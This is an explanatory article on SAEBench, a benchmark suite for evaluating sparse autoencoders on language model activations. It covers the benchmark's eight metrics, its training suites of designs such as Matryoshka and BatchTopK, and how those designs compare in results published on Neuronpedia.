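# SAEBench and its sparse autoencoder results on Neuronpedia

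## What is SAEBench, and what does Neuronpedia publish from it?

SAEBench is an open-source suite of tests that scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight metrics. An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to try to break that activity into parts a person can read. SAEBench's developers also trained more than 200 SAEs under matching conditions, so that anyone can compare a new design with them, and published the scores on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models. Chanin (2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit that finds problems with much of it.

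### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for each token, a list of numbers that encodes information about the text so far. In Gemma-2-2B, the small open Google model used for most of SAEBench's results, this vector has 2,304 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because the model tends to spread a concept over many entries and use each entry for many concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the idea that the vector is still approximately a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a set much larger than the number of entries.

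To find the directions, an SAE expands the vector and then rebuilds it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the paper that describes the benchmark, write the basic version in three lines:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix of learned weights $W_E$, adds a learned offset $b_E$, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result, $h$, has one entry for each unit in the SAE's dictionary. These units are called latents, and the number of latents is the SAE's width.

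The second line is the decoder. Each latent corresponds to one column of the matrix $W_D$, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent, then sums the results and adds a constant $b_D$ to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector.

The third line is the loss, which training minimizes. Its first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Its second term is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of all the latents' strengths, so every active latent adds to the loss. Developers also hold the columns of $W_D$ at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the columns longer, without reducing the number of active latents.

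The penalty is meant to produce a low L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Training penalizes the sum of their strengths instead, because a bare count provides no useful gradient. In an SAE with a width of 16k (16,384 latents) and an L0 of 80, about 80 latents are active on a typical token, or half a percent of the dictionary, and the rest are at zero. Training doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent. Researchers work out what a latent stands for afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts that activate it.

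### Why quality is hard to measure

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so there is nothing to check an SAE's dictionary against. Such a check is possible in some narrower settings, such as models that play board games, where the position on the board is known. Karvonen and others had earlier scored SAEs on these models, but their metrics do not carry over to language.

With no ground truth to check against, developers mostly measured what training already optimises, which is how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. They counted a new design as progress if it reconstructed better than older ones at equal sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues give the counterexample of an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1, which could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly using a single latent, and no working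 SAE could be sparser. But each latent would represent only "this token in exactly this context", so a researcher would learn no more from the dictionary than from the raw vectors.

Nobody trains an SAE like that, but the same pressure affects ordinary SAEs more mildly. One known result is feature absorption, in which a latent for something specific partly replaces a more general latent, which then fails to fire on some inputs where it should. This reduces the number of active latents without worsening reconstruction, so the SAE scores better on the usual measure.

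Other tests existed before SAEBench. A common one asked a language model to describe each latent and then checked the description on fresh text, but it often failed to tell one SAE design from another. The SAEBench developers chose to collect several such proxy metrics, measurable stand-ins for a quality that nobody can measure directly, and to run them side by side. They set five requirements for the collection:

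- Diversity: the metrics should range from basic reconstruction to performance on practical tasks, because any one of them can miss an important trade-off.
- Extensibility: a standard structure should make it easy to add new tests.
- Speed: a full evaluation should take one to two hours per SAE.
- Automation: a single script should run everything, so that nobody has to stitch separate codebases together.
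- Reproducibility: every metric should be deterministic, so that comparisons between designs are fair.

The last of these has held up worst. In an audit, Chanin reran the tests with different random seeds and found that several scores changed noticeably from run to run.

The developers chose not to combine the eight metrics into one overall score. The metrics use different scales and are noisy to different degrees, so any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Users also have different needs. Someone who reads latents by hand needs them to have clear meanings, while someone who swaps the SAE's output back into the model needs faithful reconstruction, and settings that favour one often hurt the other. A single score would hide this trade-off. SAEBench therefore can't identify a best SAE, but gives a profile of scores from which readers have to decide what matters to them.

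### Who built it, and when

The project came out of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research training programme, with a grant from Open Philanthropy and donated computing from the company Lambda. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, both independent researchers at the time, led it together. Neel Nanda supervised it with Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic. Johnny Lin, Curt Tigges and Joseph Bloom, three of the five authors who share equal credit, worked at Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Tigges and Bloom wrote the basic sparsity and reconstruction measurements with Karvonen. Lin helped run the evaluations and built the results browser. David Chanin, then at University College London, worked with Demian Till on the absorption metric. Chanin later published the 2026 audit, by then also affiliated with Decode Research.

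Neuronpedia is older than SAEBench. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and for a while it was a pixel-art game in which visitors competed to explain the neurons. In early 2024, at Bloom's urging, Lin dropped the game and refocused the site on supporting researchers.

The beta version of SAEBench appeared there on 10 December 2024, in the post *SAEBench* by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024). Version 1.0 followed in March 2025 together with a paper by Karvonen and colleagues, which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) then published in its 2025 proceedings. The number of metrics was eight in the beta announcement, seven in the abstract of the paper's first version, and eight again in the conference version. The difference seems to be RAVEL, which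 tests whether an edit to the latents can change one fact about a thing without changing its other facts. The December post described RAVEL and promised a better implementation, and the March update presented it as an addition.

### What the browser holds

Neuronpedia publishes the results of the beta and of version 1.0 as separate releases, named "SAEBench – Dec 24" and "SAEBench – Jan 25". Between the two, the developers changed how they trained the basic ReLU SAEs, added a new design and standardised the training settings, which changed some of the early findings. Anyone who quotes a score from the browser therefore needs to say which release it came from.

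SAEBench covers its own SAEs and Gemma Scope, a large series of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained and released in 2024. It also includes a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method.

| Set | Language models | Designs | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench – Dec 24 | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-70M | ReLU, TopK | 4k, 16k, 65k on Gemma-2-2B |
| SAEBench – Jan 25 | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | seven designs | 4k, 16k, 65k |
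| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | JumpReLU | 16k to 1M |
| PCA baseline | e.g. Gemma-2-2B | principal components | 2,304 on Gemma-2-2B |

PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The developers fitted it to 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent. PCA has as many components as the vector has entries, so it reconstructs activations perfectly. Nearly all of the components are active on every token, so its L0 is about 2,304, the opposite extreme from the infinitely wide SAE. If an SAE picks out concepts no better than PCA does, its sparse dictionary has added little for that purpose.

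Visitors to the browser can select a release and plot its metrics against one another across its SAEs, which differ in sparsity, width, design and length of training. The paper mostly plots scores against L0 because many of the metrics rise or fall with sparsity regardless of design, so two SAEs can score differently just because their L0 values differ.

The collection does not seem to have changed since version 1.0. As of October 2026, Neuronpedia still linked to the browser from its menu, under "SAE Evals", and featured SAE Bench among its releases. The same page listed many newer SAEs, including Gemma Scope 2 and sets that Chanin trained for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but showed no SAEBench scores for them. The table of tools in the site's documentation, *Introduction*, does not include the evaluation browser.

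A smaller set of raw results from the beta is still available in Neuronpedia's *sae-evals* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It has folders for six metrics, but none for RAVEL or for the test in which a language model describes the latents.

### The January suite

The SAEs in the January release are the part of SAEBench that allows a controlled comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka BatchTopK. The designs differ mainly in how they determine which latents stay on and in what the loss rewards. They trained each design at three widths (4k, 16k and 65k) and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They did this for two language models, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model from the research group EleutherAI. The full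 grid comes to 252 SAEs, which is consistent with the paper's "over 200".

The developers kept everything else the same as far as possible. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, in the same order, with the same learning rate and in batches of 2,048 activations. A difference between two designs with the same width and L0 is therefore unlikely to come from the data or the length of training. The developers also saved copies of some TopK and ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B during training, so users can see how the scores change.

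The paper compares SAEs of different widths trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones use more computation. A 65k SAE needs far more arithmetic per token than a 4k one. The six L0 values are also only targets. In the TopK family, a developer sets the number of active latents directly. In the other designs, it depends on the strength of a penalty, so the measured L0 can differ noticeably from the target. Measured values in the paper run up to about 1,000. Comparing whole curves of score against L0 is therefore safer than matching SAEs by their place in the grid.

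Gemma Scope does not belong in this comparison, although its scores appear in the same browser. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on different text, with a different context length, and for considerably longer. In the December post, Karvonen and colleagues warned that the comparison was not "apples to apples". For example, Gemma Scope SAEs showed more absorption than basic ReLU SAEs, but absorption also grows with training time, so the JumpReLU design, the longer training, or both could explain the difference. The developers said then that they would train their own JumpReLU SAEs, and the January suite includes them. Gemma Scope is still useful for studying what happens at widths of up to a million latents and at several depths of the same model, which the suite cannot show.

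### Scoring a new SAE

*SAE Bench*, the page of the Python package that Karvonen maintains, explains how researchers can run the tests themselves on an SAE that is not in the browser. The package accepts any SAE from SAELens, a widely used library by the same organisation as Neuronpedia, or from the library that the developers used to train their own SAEs. To test any other SAE, the researcher wraps it in an object that has a few settings and two functions, one to encode activations into latents and one to decode them back. A demonstration notebook loads one such SAE and one from the January suite, runs both through two of the tests and plots the results together.

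A graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough for Gemma-2-2B, and stored activations can take up to 100 GB of disk unless the user turns storage off. The test in which a language model judges the latents requires a paid OpenAI account, and the test on removing dangerous knowledge requires permission to use a restricted set of biology texts. The default settings match the paper's, and a frozen branch of the code pins every dependency so that users can reproduce the original results exactly. The page also recommends using the same batch size for all the SAEs being compared, because some tests give slightly different results when it changes.

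The developers recommend testing a new design with several SAEs rather than one, with L0 values spread between 20 and 200, and comparing them with baselines trained in the same way. Karvonen said in a comment on the LessWrong forum announcement, *SAEBench* (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), that training six 16k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 200 million tokens each, costs about one dollar.

Testing an SAE takes about 110 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, plus 152 minutes of one-time preparation, according to the paper's table. At those rates, a set of six SAEs needs about thirteen and a half hours, including preparation. The paper's text gives 65 and 107 minutes instead. Both figures are 45 minutes lower, which matches the time the table lists for RAVEL, so the text probably dates from the version with seven metrics, before RAVEL was added. The package has since gained a second,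 larger version of one of the probing tests, which checks how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept. This raises the times to 115 and 177 minutes, and it is also why the package page gives the number of evaluations as eight but lists nine.

The January suite's scores can also be downloaded, so researchers can plot new results against them without rerunning the old SAEs. Karvonen keeps the files on Hugging Face, and they include scores for Gemma Scope. Chanin used them to check the audit's setup by rerunning four of the tests on a 16k Gemma Scope SAE and comparing the averages with the published figures. Eight of the nine scores agreed to within 0.012. The ninth, a version of the Spurious Correlation Removal metric that switches off 500 latents at once, was 0.302, compared with the published 0.344. This score had a standard deviation of 0.037 across Chanin's five runs, so a gap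 of this size is not very surprising.

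## What do the eight metrics measure?

Karvonen and colleagues sort the eight metrics into four groups by what a user might want from an SAE. They took some of the tests from earlier work, adapted others, and designed SCR and TPP themselves. They kept several tasks at which other methods beat SAEs so that the suite would cover a wide range of criteria.

| Group | Metric | What a high score means |
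|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well from the SAE's output as from the original activation |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | A written description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing | A few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | General latents fire where they should |
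| Disentanglement | RAVEL | An edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppressing a few latents removes one subject and spares others |
| Disentanglement | SCR | Zeroing a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Disentanglement | TPP | Zeroing one concept's latents harms only that concept's probe |

### Reconstruction

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activation vector. It is based on cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The test computes this loss three times: with the model untouched ($H_{\text{orig}}$), with the SAE's output in place of the activation ($H^*$), and with the activation set to zero ($H_0$). The score is

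$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A score of 1 means that the SAE does not worsen the model's predictions, and 0 means that it worsens them as much as setting the activation to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.5 for the untouched model, 2.8 with the SAE and 12.5 with the activation at zero. The score is then (2.8 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5), or 0.97. The SAE has raised the loss by 12%, but the score is only 0.03 below 1 because zeroing the activation raises the loss far more. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter.

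The developers measure this on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and use 32,000 sequences to measure L0. The same part of the suite records other basic statistics, such as the squared reconstruction error and how often each latent fires. The firing rates show how many latents are dead, meaning they never activate.

### Interpretability

The automated interpretability test checks whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it fires. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and runs the SAE over two million tokens of text. For each latent, it picks the passages with the strongest activations and randomly samples others, favoring those with stronger activations. It marks the tokens where the latent fires and asks GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe what they have in common.

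The language model then receives 14 new, unmarked passages in shuffled order. Ten are random, two are among the strongest activators, and two come from the weighted draw. Using only the description, the model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

The effective baseline on this scale is about 0.7. If none of the ten random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answered "none of them" would be right 10 times out of 14, or 71% of the time. Chanin got about 0.69 from an SAE with random weights, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.1 higher than that.

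### k-sparse probing

k-sparse probing tests whether an SAE has one latent, or a handful, for a concept that people have labelled. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks of this kind from five datasets: professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament proceedings, programming languages in GitHub code, and topics in news articles. Each task separates one class from the rest, for example French text from text in other languages.

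For each task, the test takes 4,000 training texts and averages every latent's activation over the tokens of each text. It compares each latent's mean on texts that have the concept and texts that don't, and keeps the $k$ latents with the largest difference. It then trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on only those $k$ latents' averages and measures its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. SAEBench reports results for $k$ = 1, 2 and 5. The paper focuses on $k$ = 1 because people interpreting an SAE would like each concept to have a single latent.

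For comparison, the same procedure applied to single entries of Gemma-2-2B's raw activation vector gives an accuracy of 0.65. Chanin points out that the test is lenient because the probe sets its own threshold, so a latent that also fires weakly on unrelated text can still score well.

### Feature absorption

A latent can do well on a probing test and still unexpectedly fail to fire on some relevant inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example in a Gemma Scope SAE, found while studying how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and fired on most words that do, but not on "short". A different latent, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired instead.

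The "short" latent carried the missing information about spelling. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, zeroing it had no significant effect.

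This arrangement lowers the training loss. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $t$, so that its activation on "short" is $s + t$. An SAE with one latent along $s$ and another along $t$ has to activate both at strength 1, which gives an L0 of 2 and a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent points along $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, it can reconstruct the same vector alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which gives an L0 of 1 and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Reconstruction is just as good and the SAE is sparser, but the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on every word that starts with S.

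This can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in an artificial setting with four known features. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the SAE merged their directions in one latent, and the other latent did not fire when both features were present.

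Their original measure of absorption relied on ablation. It counted a case when every main latent for a letter was off and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. That fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has already moved the spelling information to a later token. It also misses cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed part. SAEBench therefore uses a different procedure:

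1. It takes the tokens in the model's vocabulary that contain only English letters, and trains a probe for each first letter on the model's activations. The probe supplies a direction for "starts with S".
2. It finds the main latent for the letter by k-sparse probing. It adds further latents if they clearly improve the classification, since an SAE may reasonably have separate latents for "S" and "s".
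3. On held-out tokens that the probe classifies correctly, it measures how much each active latent contributes along the letter's direction.

If $M$ is the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ is that of the absorbing ones, the absorption score for a token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

A token's absorption score is the share of the letter's representation that the absorbing latents carry. For example, if the main latents contribute 3 and the absorbing latents contribute 1, the score is 0.25. The score is zero if the main latents account for all of the letter's direction in the activation. SAEBench averages the scores over the tokens and reports one minus the average, so that higher is better, as with the other metrics.

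The default settings count any other latent as absorbing if it makes a positive contribution, however small. In the December 2024 beta, Karvonen and colleagues required an absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the letter's direction. The newer rule detects shared and partial absorption, but it can presumably also count small overlaps that have little to do with absorption.

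### Editing facts and removing subjects

The disentanglement metrics all measure whether intervening on latents changes only what it should. For RAVEL, which Jing Huang and others published in 2024 as a general test of interpretability methods, SAEBench uses facts about cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel Prize winners (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the names and question templates that the model handles most accurately.

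For example, the test might try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give the city's language as French. It encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model, which then completes sentences about Paris. To select the latents, the developers train a mask, a set of on-off switches over the dictionary, on 7,000 examples. Half of these reward changing the intended fact, and half reward leaving other facts unchanged.

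The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. RAVEL's final score is the average of the two. For a 65k Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, for a final score of 0.706. Karvonen and colleagues obtained 0.87 with a supervised method that learns its own directions instead of using an SAE's, which they treat as a practical ceiling.

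The unlearning test tries to suppress a whole subject, hazardous biology. It selects latents that fire often on texts about that subject and rarely on ordinary encyclopedia text. Whenever one of these latents fires, the test replaces its activation with a negative value, which pushes the model away from whatever the latent represents. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography.

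To reduce the effect of guessing, the test uses only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every ordering of the options. It tries several settings for each SAE and discards any that bring accuracy on the unrelated questions down to 99% or below. From the rest, it picks the setting with the lowest accuracy on the hazardous subject, since lower accuracy means better unlearning. The developers wanted to include more subjects, but Gemma-2-2B performed too poorly on most of them for forgetting to be measurable.

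### Why SCR and TPP set latents to zero

RAVEL and unlearning give latents new values, and changing a few latents by a large amount can change the model's behaviour even if the SAE has spread the concept over many. Suppose ten latents each contribute 1 unit to a concept, and a test finds only two of them. Setting those two to zero leaves 8 of the 10 units, but setting them to −4 cancels the other eight, so the concept seems to be gone.

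Zeroing latents is therefore a stricter test of whether an SAE concentrates a concept in a few latents, because it removes the concept only if the zeroed latents include all those that carry it. Karvonen and colleagues designed SCR and TPP to test this completeness and also isolation, or whether different concepts use different latents. Both tests add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latents change.

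### Spurious Correlation Removal

SCR is based on SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. A person then inspected the latents that influenced the classifier most, and the researchers zeroed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

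A benchmark can't ask a person to read latents for hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, and then tried leaving out the judge altogether. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, and SAEBench uses the cheaper version without one. It trains a second probe to recognise the unwanted cue itself, such as gender, and gives each latent an attribution score:

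$$I = (d \cdot P)(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $d$ is the latent's direction and $P$ is the probe's, so the first factor is large when the latent pushes the probe towards an answer. The second factor is the difference between the latent's average activation on texts with the cue and on texts without it. This excludes latents that fire equally often on both. SCR zeroes the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, and tests the biased classifier again on balanced data. Its own score is

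$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the ablation. The target, $A_{\text{best}}$, is the accuracy of a separate probe trained directly on the intended concept. For example, if the classifier's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the probe reaches 90%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5. The figures from the original SHIFT experiment would give 0.86. If the ablation lowers the classifier's accuracy, the score is negative.

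SAEBench averages the result over eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions with gender as the second signal, and four are pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the second signal is whether the review is positive. The test zeroes different numbers of latents, from 5 to 500. The paper mostly reports results for 20 latents, about as many as a person could reasonably inspect.

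With Gemma-2-2B, SCR often runs in the opposite direction from the usual description. Half of the people in the balanced data are male nurses or female professors. For them, the biased classifier can get either profession or gender right, but not both, so relying more on one makes it worse at the other. Gemma's professor/nurse classifier relied mainly on profession. It was 86% accurate on profession and 64% on gender, so removing gender would have done little to improve profession accuracy. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the aim is to improve whichever accuracy starts out lower. For a pair like this one, SCR zeroes the profession latents and measures the gain in gender accuracy.

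### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR requires texts with two labels that can be made to correlate, and few datasets have such labels. Karvonen and colleagues introduced TPP in the same paper on concept erasure to test whether different classes have separate latents. TPP works with any dataset that sorts text into classes. SAEBench uses five professions and five product categories as the classes.

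TPP trains a probe for each class, for example one that recognises dentists. It picks the latents that contribute most to that class, using the same attribution score but keeping only positive contributions. It then zeroes them and measures the accuracy of all the probes. If the SAE separates the classes well, zeroing the dentist latents should greatly reduce the accuracy of the dentist probe but hardly affect the probes for architects and accountants.

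The paper writes each change as accuracy after the ablation minus accuracy before it, so a drop is a negative number and a good SAE would get a negative score. The published scores are positive, however, and fit the opposite convention, which Chanin states in words as the drop on the intended probe minus the average drop on the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

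$A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the test has zeroed the latents for class $i$. If, for example, zeroing each class's latents lowered the accuracy of that class's probe by 30 percentage points and that of the other probes by 4 on average, the TPP score would be 0.26. A TPP score means little without the number of latents zeroed, because the score depends heavily on it. For one 65k Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin's average score was 0.025 with ten latents zeroed and 0.345 with 500.

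### How much of the dictionary the tests reach

Only two of the metrics, loss recovered and automated interpretability, work without labelled concepts. Loss recovered depends on every latent that fires. The interpretability test samples 1,000 latents at random, so its average score should be representative of all live latents.

The other six metrics test only labeled concepts, such as first letters, professions or facts about cities. For a 65k SAE, k-sparse probing with $k$ = 1 uses at most 35 latents, about 0.05% of the dictionary. TPP zeroes at most 200 different latents, or 0.3%, when it takes 20 for each of its ten classes. An SAE could handle these concepts well and most others badly without scoring lower on any of the six.

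Choosing which concepts to test also means guessing which ones the model uses. In the paper on concept erasure, Karvonen and colleagues warn that the concepts people find natural may not match the model's own. Where they don't match, an SAE could get a low score because it represents the model accurately.

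## Which kinds of sparse autoencoder score best?

Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs score best on about half of SAEBench's metrics at the sparsities researchers normally use, although several other designs reconstruct activations slightly better. Their lead is clearest among the widest SAEs in the January suite, and shrinks or disappears at high L0 and on a smaller language model.

### The seven designs

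The designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents.

- ReLU is the basic design, with a penalty on the latents' total strength.
- TopK has no penalty. It keeps the K strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the B × K strongest activations in a batch of B tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's result no longer depends on the rest of the batch.
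- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any activation below it.
- Gated splits the encoder into two parts. One determines which latents are on, and the other sets their strengths.
- P-anneal starts with a penalty like ReLU's and gradually changes it during training into something closer to a count of active latents.
- Matryoshka BatchTopK selects latents as BatchTopK does, but it has a different loss.

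Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed the Matryoshka loss to prevent absorption. It treats the dictionary as a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents that come after it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \left(W_D^{(m)} h^{(m)} + b_D\right) \right\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

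Here $h^{(m)}$ contains the first $m$ latents and $W_D^{(m)}$ contains their directions. The last term is a small extra loss that discourages dead latents. For a 65k SAE, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If $\mathcal{M}$ contained only the full size, this would be an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions, so training favours general concepts there. Take the word "short" again, with the activation $s + t$, where $s$ stands for "starts with S" and $t$ for "short". Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. If the "short" latent absorbs the general one, nothing in the first group fires on this word, and that group's squared error is 2. If the general latent still fires, the first group reconstructs $s$ and its squared error is only 1. The full dictionary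 can reconstruct the activation perfectly either way, so an ordinary loss gives no reason to keep the general latent on. But keeping it on uses two latents instead of one, which leaves fewer for everything else at the same L0.

Bussmann and colleagues found this pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent SAE fired on female words, including "she" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because the name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that still fired on "Lily". Training a Matryoshka SAE with five nested sizes took about 50% longer than training a standard SAE.

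### The comparison at 65k

Karvonen and colleagues focus on 65k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, where the designs differ most. At L0 values from 40 to 200, they report that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and k-sparse probing. In the March 2025 update on Neuronpedia, they call the probing result only "near best". All the designs also get similar probing scores, so it may be fairer to count four clear wins and one near-tie. Two of the four wins are on SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using at all.

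Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. The designs rank in much the same order on SCR whether the test zeroes 5 latents or 50, but the order changes at 500. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.05 for their Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% compared with 72%. At larger L0 values, the two were about equally good at preserving the model's predictions.

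These two sets of results are not independent, because Karvonen and Nanda are authors of both papers, and both papers use SAEs trained by the same recipe on the same layer. Varying the nested loss gives stronger evidence that it causes the gains. Bussmann and colleagues found that three nested sizes gave better reconstruction than five but worse absorption and SCR, as expected from a design closer to BatchTopK. Ten sizes reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but made reconstruction and automated interpretability considerably worse.

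Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructs best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappear, except that P-anneal and ReLU remain behind. This ranking doesn't predict scores on the other metrics well. Matryoshka ranks only fifth, and P-anneal has less absorption than Gated despite reconstructing worse. Apart from Matryoshka, the newer designs often differ clearly only on reconstruction, which their developers had mostly tried to improve.

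ReLU ranks last on reconstruction, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But at L0 values above 200, it scores best on k-sparse probing with a single latent and about as well as the other designs on unlearning. Matryoshka often loses its lead in this range.

Matryoshka's advantage on SCR is also absent on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that the smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work properly. That is plausible, since reconstruction follows the same pattern on both models and only the metrics based on labelled concepts differ. But the evidence for Matryoshka in this suite still comes from only one layer of one model. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage on a chess model either. They note that its activation vectors have only 512 entries, so an L0 of 150 is a large fraction of its capacity.

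### Wider dictionaries

Increasing the width from 4k to 65k generally improves reconstruction and automated interpretability in all seven designs. Absorption gets worse in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR gets worse in most designs but generally improves in Matryoshka SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a general latent splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. A latent for punctuation, for example, may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of these is easy to describe, which would help the interpretability score. But if a concept is spread over more latents, zeroing 20 of them removes less of it. The nested loss counteracts this by keeping the general latent in use.

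The drop in SCR scores at larger widths may have a simpler explanation. Twenty latents make up 0.5% of a 4k dictionary but only 0.03% of a 65k one, so the test may just be changing less of the wider SAE. Karvonen and colleagues compared 16k and 65k SAEs with between 5 and 500 latents zeroed, and the non-Matryoshka designs still tended to do worse at the larger width, so the choice of 20 latents is unlikely to be the cause. However, each comparison zeroed the same number of latents in both SAEs, which is still a four times smaller share of the wider one. Zeroing 5 latents at 16k and 20 at 65k would be a more direct test.

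The paper is also inconsistent about which designs improve with width. In the main text, Karvonen and colleagues write that only Matryoshka's disentanglement improves. In the caption of the chart for this check, they write that SCR improves for ReLU too, although ReLU has the lowest scores and Matryoshka the highest. Nothing in the ReLU design prevents splitting, so splitting is probably not the only thing that affects how scores change with width.

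The Gemma Scope SAEs, which all use the JumpReLU design, extend the comparison to a million latents. On both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, loss recovered and automated interpretability keep improving up to that width, while absorption, SCR and TPP keep getting worse. Google DeepMind trained these SAEs for much longer than those in the January suite, so undertraining alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

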